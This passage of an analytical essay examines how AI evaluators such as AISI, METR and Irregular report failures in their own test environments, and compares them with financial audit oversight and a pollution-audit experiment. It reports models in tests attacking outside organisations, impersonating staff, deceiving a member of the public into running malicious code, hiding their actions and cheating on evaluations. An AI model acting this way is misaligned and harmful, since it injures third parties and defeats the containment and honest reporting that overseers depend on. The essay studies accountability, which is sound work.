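AISI described the harm more favourably than the details justify. It called the attempts unsuccessful and said it had found no resulting real-world harm, although it acknowledged that some actions had "a limited real-world effect". According to the technical report, parts of which Willison reproduced, a member of the public ran the malicious code, and the agent briefly had access to the environment where it ran. Nothing worse happened because this person was suspicious and had isolated that environment. AISI did acknowledge that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

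AISI also reviewed its own performance generously. It described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", which is a judgement for an outside reviewer to make. It also said it had identified the behaviour "through our own procedures", which is only just accurate. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't flag it until July 28, when it detected unusual data leaving one of the test machines. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. By that time, however, someone on GitHub had already challenged the code publicly, and the agent had tried to hide what it had done.

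The institute also wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and that the incident happened in "a controlled evaluation". But AISI is supposed to uncover dangerous behaviour without exposing strangers to it. It is also odd to call an evaluation controlled when the models had open internet access and nobody was watching them live. Much like Irregular, AISI wrote that its 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and clustered into a few connected behaviours. Unlike Irregular, it gave readers who disagree the 19 cases, 10 runs and 122 attempts to work with.

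AISI's public summary also doesn't mention that on July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had published a post reporting that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI wrote that the behaviour in the incident was of an extent and severity it "did not anticipate", and that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed to be told not to attack outsiders. The earlier finding was a recent warning that models would not keep to the intended way of completing a task, and readers trying to judge whether the incident was foreseeable would have wanted to know about it. However, cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger, and AISI could reasonably have failed to predict the second from the first.

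AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task could be solved as intended. On October 1, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* described the security changes AISI had made and the work that remained. This list of unfinished work, published two months later when most of the press had moved on, gives outsiders a way to hold AISI accountable. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on October 23, examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the open-source project and what could be learned about oversight. AISI had also tested for this behavior in simulations, and reported on September 28 that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than its predecessors.

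These follow-ups show more persistence than a single statement would, but they are still AISI's reviews of its own work. AISI also intended to commission a separate review from METR. When it announced that plan in August, the two organisations were still working out what the review would cover.

### METR's two security incidents

METR's security matters beyond its staff, because the reviews that AISI and Anthropic want from it would require it to hold their confidential material.

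In March 2026, an attacker broke into an application that a METR researcher had put online from a personal account. The login protection had failed without warning, and the application held a key to METR's account for using publicly available models. Over three weeks, the attacker spent credits worth about $600,000. METR explained that it took so long to notice because its evaluations routinely use very large amounts of computing, its staff were used to strange error messages, and the developer had given it the credits for free, so no bill arrived.

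In May, attackers who seemed to want access to advanced models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool with a flaw that could have let someone read unpublished evaluation data. The database was meant to hold only results from public models, but METR had also put some sensitive material in it by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR believes the attackers tried the tool in passing and never discovered the flaw. In a footnote, it admitted that it had taken the tool offline during its first response and then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

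An organisation mainly concerned with its image would have left out that footnote. The summary at the top is more favourable to METR, describing both incidents as "near-misses" with limited consequences. METR believes nobody got in during the May incident, so the term is accurate there. But in March someone stole a key and used $600,000 worth of a developer's services, which was not a near-miss even if METR itself lost no money.

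Before publishing, METR showed its text to several of the AI companies it works with and made "some minor wording changes" in response. The companies had an interest in the wording because the text described how METR had protected access and information they had entrusted to it. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but it didn't name the companies or say what the changes were, so readers can't check that they were minor. METR could have published the earlier wording or a list of what the companies asked for, unless the changes protected confidential details.

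Calif, METR's security consultant, provided the outside check on METR's investigation of the March theft. It validated METR's findings and made its own assessment of how far the attacker had got. This is better than no check, but METR pays Calif and has since given it more work. The public learned of the theft about five months after it happened, and METR's list of remedies was accurate as of July 30, a month before publication. The remedies are at least specific. METR hired a head of security, added spending alerts where it could, separated its public systems from its internal ones and began reviewing applications before researchers put them online. An auditor could check all of these, but an ordinary reader can confirm very few.

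METR gave far less detail on whether its own tests had ever let a model attack someone. It promised a fuller update on its scan, which it rightly called initial, but did not say how many runs it had scanned, how far back they went or what it had looked for. Those details matter because a first search can be incomplete, as Anthropic's was. Until readers know what METR's scan covered, they cannot treat it as evidence that METR's tests were properly contained.

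### An account from the affected party

The October events are different because the agents' target, Epoch AI, wrote the account. It reported three events in which agents had probed its website and impersonated members of its staff, stated that the agents had accessed no private data, and named Trajectory Labs. The public therefore did not have to rely on an evaluator to learn that something had gone wrong, or who was involved.

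Affected parties had done this before. Willison noted that Hugging Face first wrote about the July break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. On July 28, Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, when OpenAI had not yet fully explained how its models had got out. In the autumn, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records for activity by OpenAI's agents. It found edits to its wikis, failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool, and heavy traffic. Those agents belonged to a developer and were not in an outside evaluator's test, but the evidence was of the same kind because it came from the systems the agents had acted on.

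Such evidence is valuable because the affected party can examine logs that the evaluator never sees. When an evaluator reports that a model took no private data, it is usually inferring this from what the model did on the evaluator's side of the connection. Epoch AI could check its own server. But Epoch AI, like the evaluator, has an interest in reporting that "no private data was accessed", because any organisation that people trust with their information has reason to reassure them after an attack. The claim would be stronger if both sides' logs supported it.

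Few affected parties could write such an account. Epoch AI studies AI models and Hugging Face has its own security team, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. The owner of the obscure website that shared a name with Irregular's invented company probably couldn't have told an AI agent from an ordinary attacker, or traced the agent to a test. Even a capable organisation sees only what reaches its own systems. If the agents that probed Epoch AI's site had tried other sites that day, the evaluator's logs might be the only record of all the attempts.

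## Why might an evaluator give an incomplete account?

An evaluator may leave something out of an incident report because it owes a customer confidentiality, because its lawyers advised caution, because it does not know the answer yet, or because it wants to look better. When a report omits a total, for example, it is hard for outsiders to tell which of these reasons applies.

### Income, access and confidentiality

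Evaluators have few developers to work for. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Of these, 68 per cent were the developers' own. The rest came from a small group of organisations that work with multiple developers, and developers help to fund some of them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that developers control the terms whether they pay for an evaluation or merely allow it, so independent testing depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

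A developer can make an evaluator's work harder without ending the relationship. Axios reported that testers often share a single capped connection to a model and reach the cap before they can finish a thorough evaluation. A developer can also stop the work, as Anthropic did after the July discoveries when it paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them with a list of practices it had asked every such tester to adopt. That was a sensible precaution, but it also shows how much power a customer has over an evaluator.

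Evaluators differ in how much they would lose if a developer stopped working with them. Irregular has roughly 45 employees, according to Frenkel in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, and losing one of its large customers would presumably hurt it. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and could lose access to a model without losing its income. Buck, of the safety research group Redwood, who wrote about outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, said that being shut out by developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" to Redwood.

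An evaluator that depends on its customers might be fairly open about its own mistakes, which they already know about, but say little about its customers' mistakes. Irregular's August report is consistent with this. Irregular admitted the mistake over the company name but did not criticise any customer, even though Anthropic had already listed checks that both companies could have made. Sharing the blame would have helped Irregular, so its restraint suggests either dependence or ordinary courtesy.

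Confidentiality can also lead an evaluator to leave things out, even when no one is worried about losing business. METR sorts the information it holds into four levels of sensitivity, and puts "internal incidents" in the highest, together with model architectures and release dates. An evaluator with a similar policy would have to decide whether a failure on its own machines was its own incident or its customer's. Publishing even the total number of cases can reveal confidential information. By August 14, Irregular's customers had made five cases public. If Irregular had published a higher number, readers would have known that some cases were not yet public, and might have guessed which developer had not yet spoken.

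Developers also have competitive reasons for secrecy. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability only once it has verifiable evidence. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also reveals the laboratory's progress to a rival, which may then invest faster. In Ding's model, more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often because they lose more if a rival speeds up. An account of what an unreleased model did on the open internet could reveal similar information. But this is a weak excuse for saying little about the Irregular cases, since Irregular itself says that most leading models could easily exploit the website.

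Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for a report whose conclusions depend on private facts that it leaves out. An evaluator reporting on its own failure may be protecting both the developer's secrets and its own, and readers can't tell which omissions are for the developer's benefit. The evaluator could at least mark where the developer's confidentiality kept it from saying more.

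### Lawsuits and spoiled results

An evaluator whose test environment let a model break into an unrelated organisation's systems has reason to worry about legal claims from that organisation. The Record noted that the incidents could raise questions under computer-misuse and data-protection law. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer its questions about possible legal action by the affected organisations or contact from the police. Robinson (2026), who runs the legal-technology publication ComplexDiscovery, pointed out that outsiders do not know how the contracts divide liability, and that there is no settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations. If an evaluator admits that it should have checked the connection, a court could therefore use the admission in deciding what the evaluator ought to have done.

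The same worry can affect the investigation before anyone drafts a report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, reports that companies trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Its evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks, and it predicts the same behavior with AI. An evaluator could avoid asking its engineers to write down the cause of a failure, then truthfully say that it has not established one.

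US court rules give only limited protection against incomplete accounts. Robinson explains that a company may have to preserve relevant logs if it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but that it faces the most serious penalties for losing them only if it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. These rules cover what a company keeps, so an evaluator could preserve every log and still publish a report with very little detail.

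Evaluators also have a stake in their test results, though this has received much less attention. An open network can make a model look more capable than it is. Robinson describes how Frontier Security, a US firm, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The network blocked most of the web but left the software platform GitHub reachable for maintenance, and the model downloaded the benchmark's files from there and read the answers. Results can also be too low. If a model leaves the exercise and breaks into a real company, it may never find the flag, and an automatic scorer would record a failure despite the successful attack.

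Some of Irregular's test machines had been online since at least January. If Irregular conceded that the fault might have affected every test in that period, it might have to repeat them, and its customers might have to correct what they had published. Its August report did not discuss whether the open connection had changed any scores. The report also traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", which limited the number of results that readers had reason to doubt. The customers had little incentive to question this account because they had relied on those results themselves.

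### How a truthful report can mislead

An evaluator under these pressures can give an incomplete account without lying. It has to choose what to count, what to compare it with, whose losses to describe, and when to publish, and each choice has more than one defensible answer.

Even specialists in recording incidents count them differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, treats a case as a "variant" of an earlier one if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. By that rule, Anthropic was right to count four attacks by one model on one company as a single incident, but Irregular could not merge cases that involved different models and different harms. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, covers the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases together, which is sensible for following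 a news story but would be a poor way to count victims.

A broad definition can greatly increase the number of incidents reported. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Both figures can be right if the larger one includes events that are much less serious. The problem arises when an organisation chooses the definition after seeing the results. US nuclear operators do not have that choice, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes criteria for "abnormal occurrences" and decides which events meet them. It reported nine for the 2025 financial year.

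The choice of denominator can change a rate just as much. Suppose an evaluator did 100,000 runs. In 2,000 of them the model had an open connection, and in 200 of those 2,000 it also could not reach its intended target. If models attacked outsiders in 10 of those 200 runs, the evaluator could truthfully report a rate of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 200 or 1 in 20. The first rate is useful for planning how many logs to search. The last is the best guide to how a model behaves when it cannot reach its target but has an open connection. Reporting all three would let readers choose the one they need.

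Outsiders cannot work out the missing rates by collecting published cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assembled 336 records of failures by AI agents, and found that the type of disclosure accounted for much of the apparent pattern in how serious the outcomes were and how independently the agents had acted. It warns against treating such a collection as a measure of how often agents fail in use. (The registry's creators work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.)

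Statements about harm depend on whose harm the writer has in mind. An evaluator naturally tells its customers that their data is safe, since they will ask about that first. If it defines harm as stolen data, it can leave out the time an affected party spends changing passwords and checking its systems. A finding of "no evidence of harm" also proves very little if the affected party has deleted its logs. Robinson notes that the best record of an agent's actions may be in logs that an organisation neither monitors nor routinely keeps.

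Timing matters partly because a statement can be true when it is made but leave out past incidents. In early August, Irregular's spokesperson told The Record that there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faults in the set-up or incidents that nobody had yet disclosed. An evaluator that has closed the connection can truthfully say that no issues are open, even if some victims have not been announced. An evaluator that waits for its customers to publish first can also limit its account to what readers already know. The delay may be courteous to the customers, but an affected party that has not been told could meanwhile keep using passwords that have been stolen.

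### Who benefits from the word "misconfiguration"?

An evaluator and a developer may both want to blame a misconfiguration. Doing so makes the developer's model look like a tool that someone left connected, and the evaluator's error look like an ordinary mistake that can be fixed in a day. They would still disagree about whose mistake it was.

Much of what the companies wrote in the summer fits this. Irregular took care not to blame the models, writing that the incident revealed nothing "particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model". OpenAI stressed that its case involved no sophisticated escape. Anthropic used the open connection to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The companies agreed less about fault. Meta blamed Irregular outright, and Anthropic wrote on August 31 that its "internal security posture was not a contributing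 factor", although the same post admitted that its security work had missed outside evaluations.

But this explanation could suit everyone and still be true. The connection was open, and no one has produced evidence that a model in these tests broke through a barrier. The companies also didn't keep to one explanation, even though a shared interest would have favored it. In September, Anthropic withdrew its view that the incidents were mainly an operational failure and blamed its models' reasoning and recklessness as well.

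Irregular's interest is also less simple than the theory assumes. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Frenkel that the company had made an error but that the models had compounded it by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. (Frenkel's article wrongly included the Hugging Face breach among Irregular's tests.) Lahav's account takes some of the blame off Irregular and is good for its business, because developers need testers more if their models are powerful. His account is hard to reconcile with Irregular's written claim that the incident showed nothing notable about any model.

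The theory better explains what the companies were slow to investigate. Anthropic, for example, did not test its models' stated belief that they were in a simulation until after its July report. Agreement between an evaluator and its customer is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI relied partly on Irregular's investigation, so the two companies' statements are not independent.

### When disclosure pays: an illustration

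A simple calculation shows how these pressures could affect the decision to publish. The numbers are invented. Suppose that an evaluator knows about a containment failure that nobody else has noticed. Disclosing it costs *D*, in lost business, legal fees and embarrassment. If the evaluator stays silent and the failure comes out anyway, it pays a larger cost *L*. The probability of exposure is *p*, so the expected cost of silence is *pL*, and disclosure pays when

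*D* < *pL*.

With *D* = 10 and *L* = 40, the evaluator should disclose if *p* is above 10/40, or 0.25. Suppose each of *k* customers independently has a 0.1 probability of finding the failure and making it public. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^*k*.

| Customers | Probability of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 4.0 | Silence |
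| 2 | 0.19 | 7.6 | Silence |
| 3 | 0.27 | 10.8 | Disclosure |
| 4 | 0.34 | 13.8 | Disclosure |

With these numbers, an evaluator keeps quiet if it has one customer but reports the fault if it has four. Having several customers may therefore encourage candour, both because more people might find the fault and because the evaluator depends less on each customer for income, which would lower *D*.

Once one customer has published, the evaluator can also confirm that case and say nothing about the rest. Suppose this brings a loss of 2, since the case is already public, and three customers have yet to find their own cases. If later exposure still brings a loss of 40, the expected total is 2 + 0.27 × 40, or about 12.8, which is worse than the loss of 10 from full disclosure. But if the evaluator has already described everything as one underlying issue, a further case may seem to add little. If exposure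 then brings a loss of only 20, the expected total falls to about 7.4, and confirming only the public case becomes the best choice. The break-even point is an exposure loss of about 30. Vague wording in the first statement can therefore benefit an evaluator considerably, even if every word of it is true.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that customers detect faults independently. Customers that rely on the same assurance from the evaluator, or see the same incomplete logs, are likely to miss the same faults. In the extreme case, either all of them find a fault or none do, so the probability of exposure stays at 0.10 however many customers there are. The evaluator would then be better off staying silent even with four customers.

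After one customer discovers a fault, others become more likely to learn of it. In July, each warning prompted the next, so the chance that a second customer would learn of the fault was far above 0.1. But a customer that knows about a failure may not publish it. Google, for example, said nothing publicly until mid-September. If each of four customers has a 0.1 chance of finding the failure but publishes only half the time, the probability of exposure falls to about 0.19, which is below the threshold again.

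The first stage of the calculation does not apply to Irregular, which, according to Anthropic, learned of the fault from a customer. Irregular faced the later choice about cases that its customers had not yet made public, and its contracts may have ruled out full disclosure regardless of the consequences. The calculation also leaves out the affected parties' losses, because the evaluator does not bear them unless someone sues. A company whose passwords a model has taken needs to know even if the chance of the incident becoming public is one in a hundred.

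### The case for self-reporting

Even so, the evaluator usually has to be a main source for the account, because its engineers know the system best. They know which machines were supposed to be sealed, which scenarios shared them and which customers used them. An outsider would need weeks to learn this, much of it from the same engineers.

Disclosure can also increase trust in an evaluator. The Record's critical article about Irregular presented AISI as the better example because AISI had named the models, given the number of actions and the times of detection, and committed to an independent review. The comparison favoured AISI even though it had not been monitoring the test live when one of the models tried to deceive real people. If such a gain in trust is worth 3 in the calculation above, the net loss from disclosure falls to 7 and the threshold to 0.175, which two customers are enough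 to pass. A commercial evaluator might gain less, since its customers may value discretion more than newspapers do.

Many engineers favour "blameless" reviews, which look for the causes of an error without punishing whoever made it. Honeycomb's *Negotiating Priorities Around Incident Investigations*, a blog post from a company that sells software-monitoring tools, explains that people contribute less to an investigation when they fear a reprimand. In July, Anthropic similarly approached the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". An investigator with powers to punish might get more documents but fewer honest explanations. This is a good reason to leave an engineer's name out of a public report, but it does not justify leaving out how many organisations the models attacked. Honeycomb publishes detailed reports with names and project plans removed.

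Early reports also often contain honest mistakes. Honeycomb considers anything promised within two business days of an incident "guaranteed to be superficial", so it sometimes publishes a quick preliminary account and a fuller one later. Anthropic published its first report a week after starting its review, and said in September that wanting to disclose quickly had limited its analysis. Waiting until September would have avoided some errors, but OpenAI, Meta and Google might have learned much later that their own models had been online.

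Haste explains Anthropic's undercount in July better than it explains the company's early judgement about the models. A hurried search is bound to miss cases, so the undercount is no sign of bias. The judgement is more suspect, because even in a hurry Anthropic could have said that it did not yet know why the models had acted as they did. It instead chose the explanation more favourable to its product, although it had promised to update the report if details changed, and later did.

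## How does financial auditing deal with auditors' own failures?

Financial auditors work under pressures much like those on AI evaluators. The company whose accounts they check hires and pays them, much of what they see is confidential, and the investors who rely on their opinion cannot repeat the work. Accountants have had far longer to write rules about these pressures, and one of the firmest is that auditors may not review their own work. For example, a firm that prepared a listed company's accounts may not also audit them.

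### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants lists five threats to an accountant's objectivity in its code of ethics. All five can arise when an AI evaluator reports on a failure in its own test environment.

| Threat | Example in an audit | Example for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor depends on one client for much of its income | Disclosing the failure would cost the evaluator customers |
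| Self-review | The auditor helped to prepare the accounts | The evaluator investigates a network that it set up |
| Advocacy | The auditor argues the client's case in a dispute | The evaluator defends a customer's model in public |
| Familiarity | The auditor has worked with the client's managers for many years | The investigator has a close relative at the developer |
| Intimidation | The client threatens to change auditors | The developer hints that it may withdraw access to its models |

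An auditor who identifies a threat has to remove it, reduce it to an acceptable level or turn down the work. For listed companies, banks and insurers, the code bars the auditor from providing any other service that might create a self-review threat, even with safeguards.

These rules stop an auditor's other work for a client from compromising the audit. They help less when the audit itself goes wrong, because the audit firm usually knows best what its staff did and has a strong incentive to prefer an innocent explanation. Someone outside the firm has to check, and in the United States the collapse of Enron changed who did the checking.

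### From peer review to inspection

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

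Under the profession's peer review system, a firm that audited public companies had another firm examine it every three years. The reviewer read manuals and working papers, interviewed staff, and then gave an unmodified (satisfactory), modified or adverse opinion. According to *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010), Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report in December 2001, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents.

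The main complaint about peer review was that firms chose their own reviewers. Lennox and Pittman looked at 907 cases in which a firm had two reviews in a row. Firms changed reviewer after 18 of 26 modified or adverse opinions (69 per cent), compared with 283 of 881 unmodified ones (32 per cent). This suggests that firms avoided reviewers who had criticised them, although there was only weak evidence that they got better opinions by switching. About 97 per cent of the 1,982 reviews in the study were unmodified, and nearly half of those still listed at least one weakness.

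In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that employs and assigns its own inspectors. Fees on public companies have funded it from the start, so an audit firm neither chooses nor pays its inspector. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the others at least every three years.

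Peer reviewers were practising auditors with current knowledge, and one critic quoted by Lennox and Pittman argued that the PCAOB had given up this expertise for the appearance of independence. The loss was probably modest, since PCAOB inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public accounting. The PCAOB is also independent of the firms but not of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which appoints its board and approves its budget. The SEC cut that budget by 9.4 per cent for 2026, according to Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*.

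Inspectors review a selection of a firm's audits. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* states that an inspection is not designed to review all of a firm's audits or to identify every deficiency in those it reviews. A clean inspection report therefore does not guarantee that the firm's other audits were sound.

### Did inspection work better?

Lennox and Pittman tested whether companies paid attention to peer reviews and PCAOB reports when choosing an auditor. In the year after a modified or adverse peer review, 27 per cent of audit firms had a net loss of clients and 6 per cent had a net gain. After a peer review that found no weaknesses, 8 per cent had a net loss and 17 per cent had a net gain. The study's 545 PCAOB reports, which ran to the end of 2007, had no comparable effect. Firms with several reported weaknesses were about as likely to gain clients (32 per cent) as to lose them (34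 per cent).

The contents of the two kinds of report probably explain this. Clients responded most to a peer reviewer's overall verdict and to weaknesses in a firm's quality controls, the procedures meant to keep all its audits up to standard. PCAOB reports gave no overall verdict and initially withheld criticism of quality controls. They listed faults in particular audits, and large firms tended to have longer lists simply because inspectors looked at more of their work. Lennox and Pittman concluded that people knew less about audit firms' quality under PCAOB inspections than under peer review.

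Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, reached a more favourable conclusion by studying investors. Companies' auditors came under inspection at different times, which helped the researchers separate its effect from other changes in the period. Once the new oversight applied, investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news and trading around annual reports increased, which suggests that investors found the audited figures more believable.

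The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Inspection could make audits in general more trustworthy even if its reports gave companies little help in choosing between auditors. Neither study measured the accuracy of audits directly, but together they suggest that inspection is better for improving audits and that peer review's fuller reports are better for informing outsiders. A regulator could in principle inspect auditors and also publish fuller reports, but Sarbanes-Oxley restricts what the PCAOB may publish.

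### Twelve months to fix the problem

PCAOB's *Remediation Spotlight* explains that, under Section 104(g)(2) of the Act, criticism of a firm's quality controls stays private if the firm addresses it to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. The criticism appears in Part II of the report, which the PCAOB leaves out of the version it first publishes. The public part describes the deficient audits but does not name the companies audited.

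The case for this bargain is that it gives a firm a reason to fix problems quickly. If the PCAOB published everything at once, the firm would already have been embarrassed and would gain less by fixing the problem within the year. Secrecy may also make staff more willing to show inspectors what is wrong. Another part of the Act keeps documents prepared for the inspectors out of civil lawsuits, which reduces the fear that a frank written account will help someone sue. An AI evaluator whose lawyers discourage engineers from writing down the cause of a failure has no such protection.

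However, the law keeps private the information that clients seem to value most. PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process* describes the test as "substantial, good faith progress" towards the relevant goal, not a complete fix, so a serious weakness could remain private while the firm is still working on it.

Publication can also come very late. Lennox and Pittman found that reports appeared an average of 8.5 months after inspectors finished their fieldwork, so the public would typically have had to wait more than 20 months to read a criticism that the firm had ignored. The wait could be much longer, as when the PCAOB criticised Deloitte's quality controls in a report of May 2008 and made the criticism public in October 2011. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* says that firms must take meaningful steps within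 the 12 months, even if they address the criticism later.

Some of the secrecy comes from the PCAOB's own choices, not from the law. In a speech, PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a board member explained that the form and content of the public reports were mostly up to the PCAOB. The early Board decided to include only limited kinds of deficiency and to leave out the companies' names. A later Board added a section on further deficiencies for the six largest firms.

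On balance, it is reasonable to let a firm keep a weakness private while repairing it, provided that the weakness has not yet hurt anyone and an inspector knows about it and can enforce the deadline. This is much harder to defend once there are victims. Under a similar arrangement for AI evaluators, Irregular might have kept its missing network checks private while it fixed the problem, but it would have had no good reason to withhold the number of organisations its customers' models had attacked.

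### QC 1000 and the duty to evaluate oneself

A new PCAOB standard, QC 1000, is the closest parallel in auditing to an evaluator's report on its own failure. It requires an audit firm to set goals for the quality of its work, identify what could prevent it from meeting them, and put controls in place. The firm monitors the controls, fixes any deficiencies, and judges once a year whether the system is effective. It reports its conclusion to the PCAOB on a nonpublic form.

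QC 1000 therefore requires firms to review their own quality controls. This is compatible with the ban on auditors reviewing their own work, because the firm's conclusion about itself is not meant to be final. The PCAOB can compare it with what inspectors find, and a firm that calls its controls effective can expect questions if inspectors then find a series of bad audits.

As of early December 2026, no firm has had to make such a report, because QC 1000 does not take effect until December 15. The PCAOB adopted the standard in May 2024 to replace standards that the accountants' own professional body had written decades earlier, and the SEC approved it that September (Federal Register, 2024). The PCAOB then postponed the start by a year (PCAOB, 2025) and amended the standard in September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the amendments on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC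 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). They did not change the effective date (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*).

The first results will take longer. PolicyRisk's *Auditors Gain Year-Long Breather on New Rules* (2025) gave September 30, 2027 as the date for firms' first evaluations, with reports due two months later. The amendments have since allowed each firm to choose its own evaluation date. There is no evidence yet on how honestly firms will evaluate themselves.

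The amendments also removed the part of QC 1000 that dealt most directly with self-review. The 2024 version required the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The Board voted unanimously to drop this requirement and another that made firms design a full system even if they did no work to which it would apply, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. Peirce (2024), an SEC commissioner, had objected to the design requirement when the SEC approved the standard. The PCAOB intended the amendments as a whole to reduce costs and bring QC 1000 closer to other quality standards without weakening investor protection.

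Audit firms can perhaps do without the outside expert because they still have inspectors. AI evaluators have none, so such an expert might be the only outsider to see how an evaluator reached its conclusion. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, reported in June that the PCAOB's chairman also wants inspections to focus more on firms' quality controls. Such inspections could find the cause of many bad audits at once, but they would be weaker if inspectors relied on a firm's account of its controls and looked at fewer audits.

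Under another amendment, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now has to check other audits for similar ones only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong conclusion. This sensibly avoids long searches over trivial mistakes. Even the relaxed rule would be demanding for an AI evaluator. An open internet connection can change a model's test score, so an evaluator following the same principle would have to look beyond the "single evaluation scenario" that Irregular described.

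### An experiment with pollution auditors

Strict-looking rules about independence can achieve very little. The best evidence on what works comes from a two-year experiment in environmental auditing that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certification if they filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. The average audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than it would have cost to take the measurements properly, and some auditors had evidently not taken all of them.

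The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues assigned 233 of them at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
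- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. These "back-checks" usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure the old system, the researchers also arranged back-checks at some of the plants that had stayed in it. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. The auditors had apparently been inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

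Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors choosing to join it.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The average reduction is less certain than the finding about false reports, since the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the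 influence of a few extreme readings.

Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each part of the system contributed, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised that change. They also argued that the parts depended on one another. An auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money if nobody repeated the measurements, and back-checks would have less effect if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. Over a longer period, the colleges doing the back-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

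The auditors in the experiment misreported somebody else's pollution, mainly to please a client. An AI evaluator reporting a fault in its own network is also reviewing its own work, a problem that random assignment and central payment would not remove. Back-checks could help with both problems because they produce a second measurement that the evaluator did not make.

### What a SOC 2 report shows

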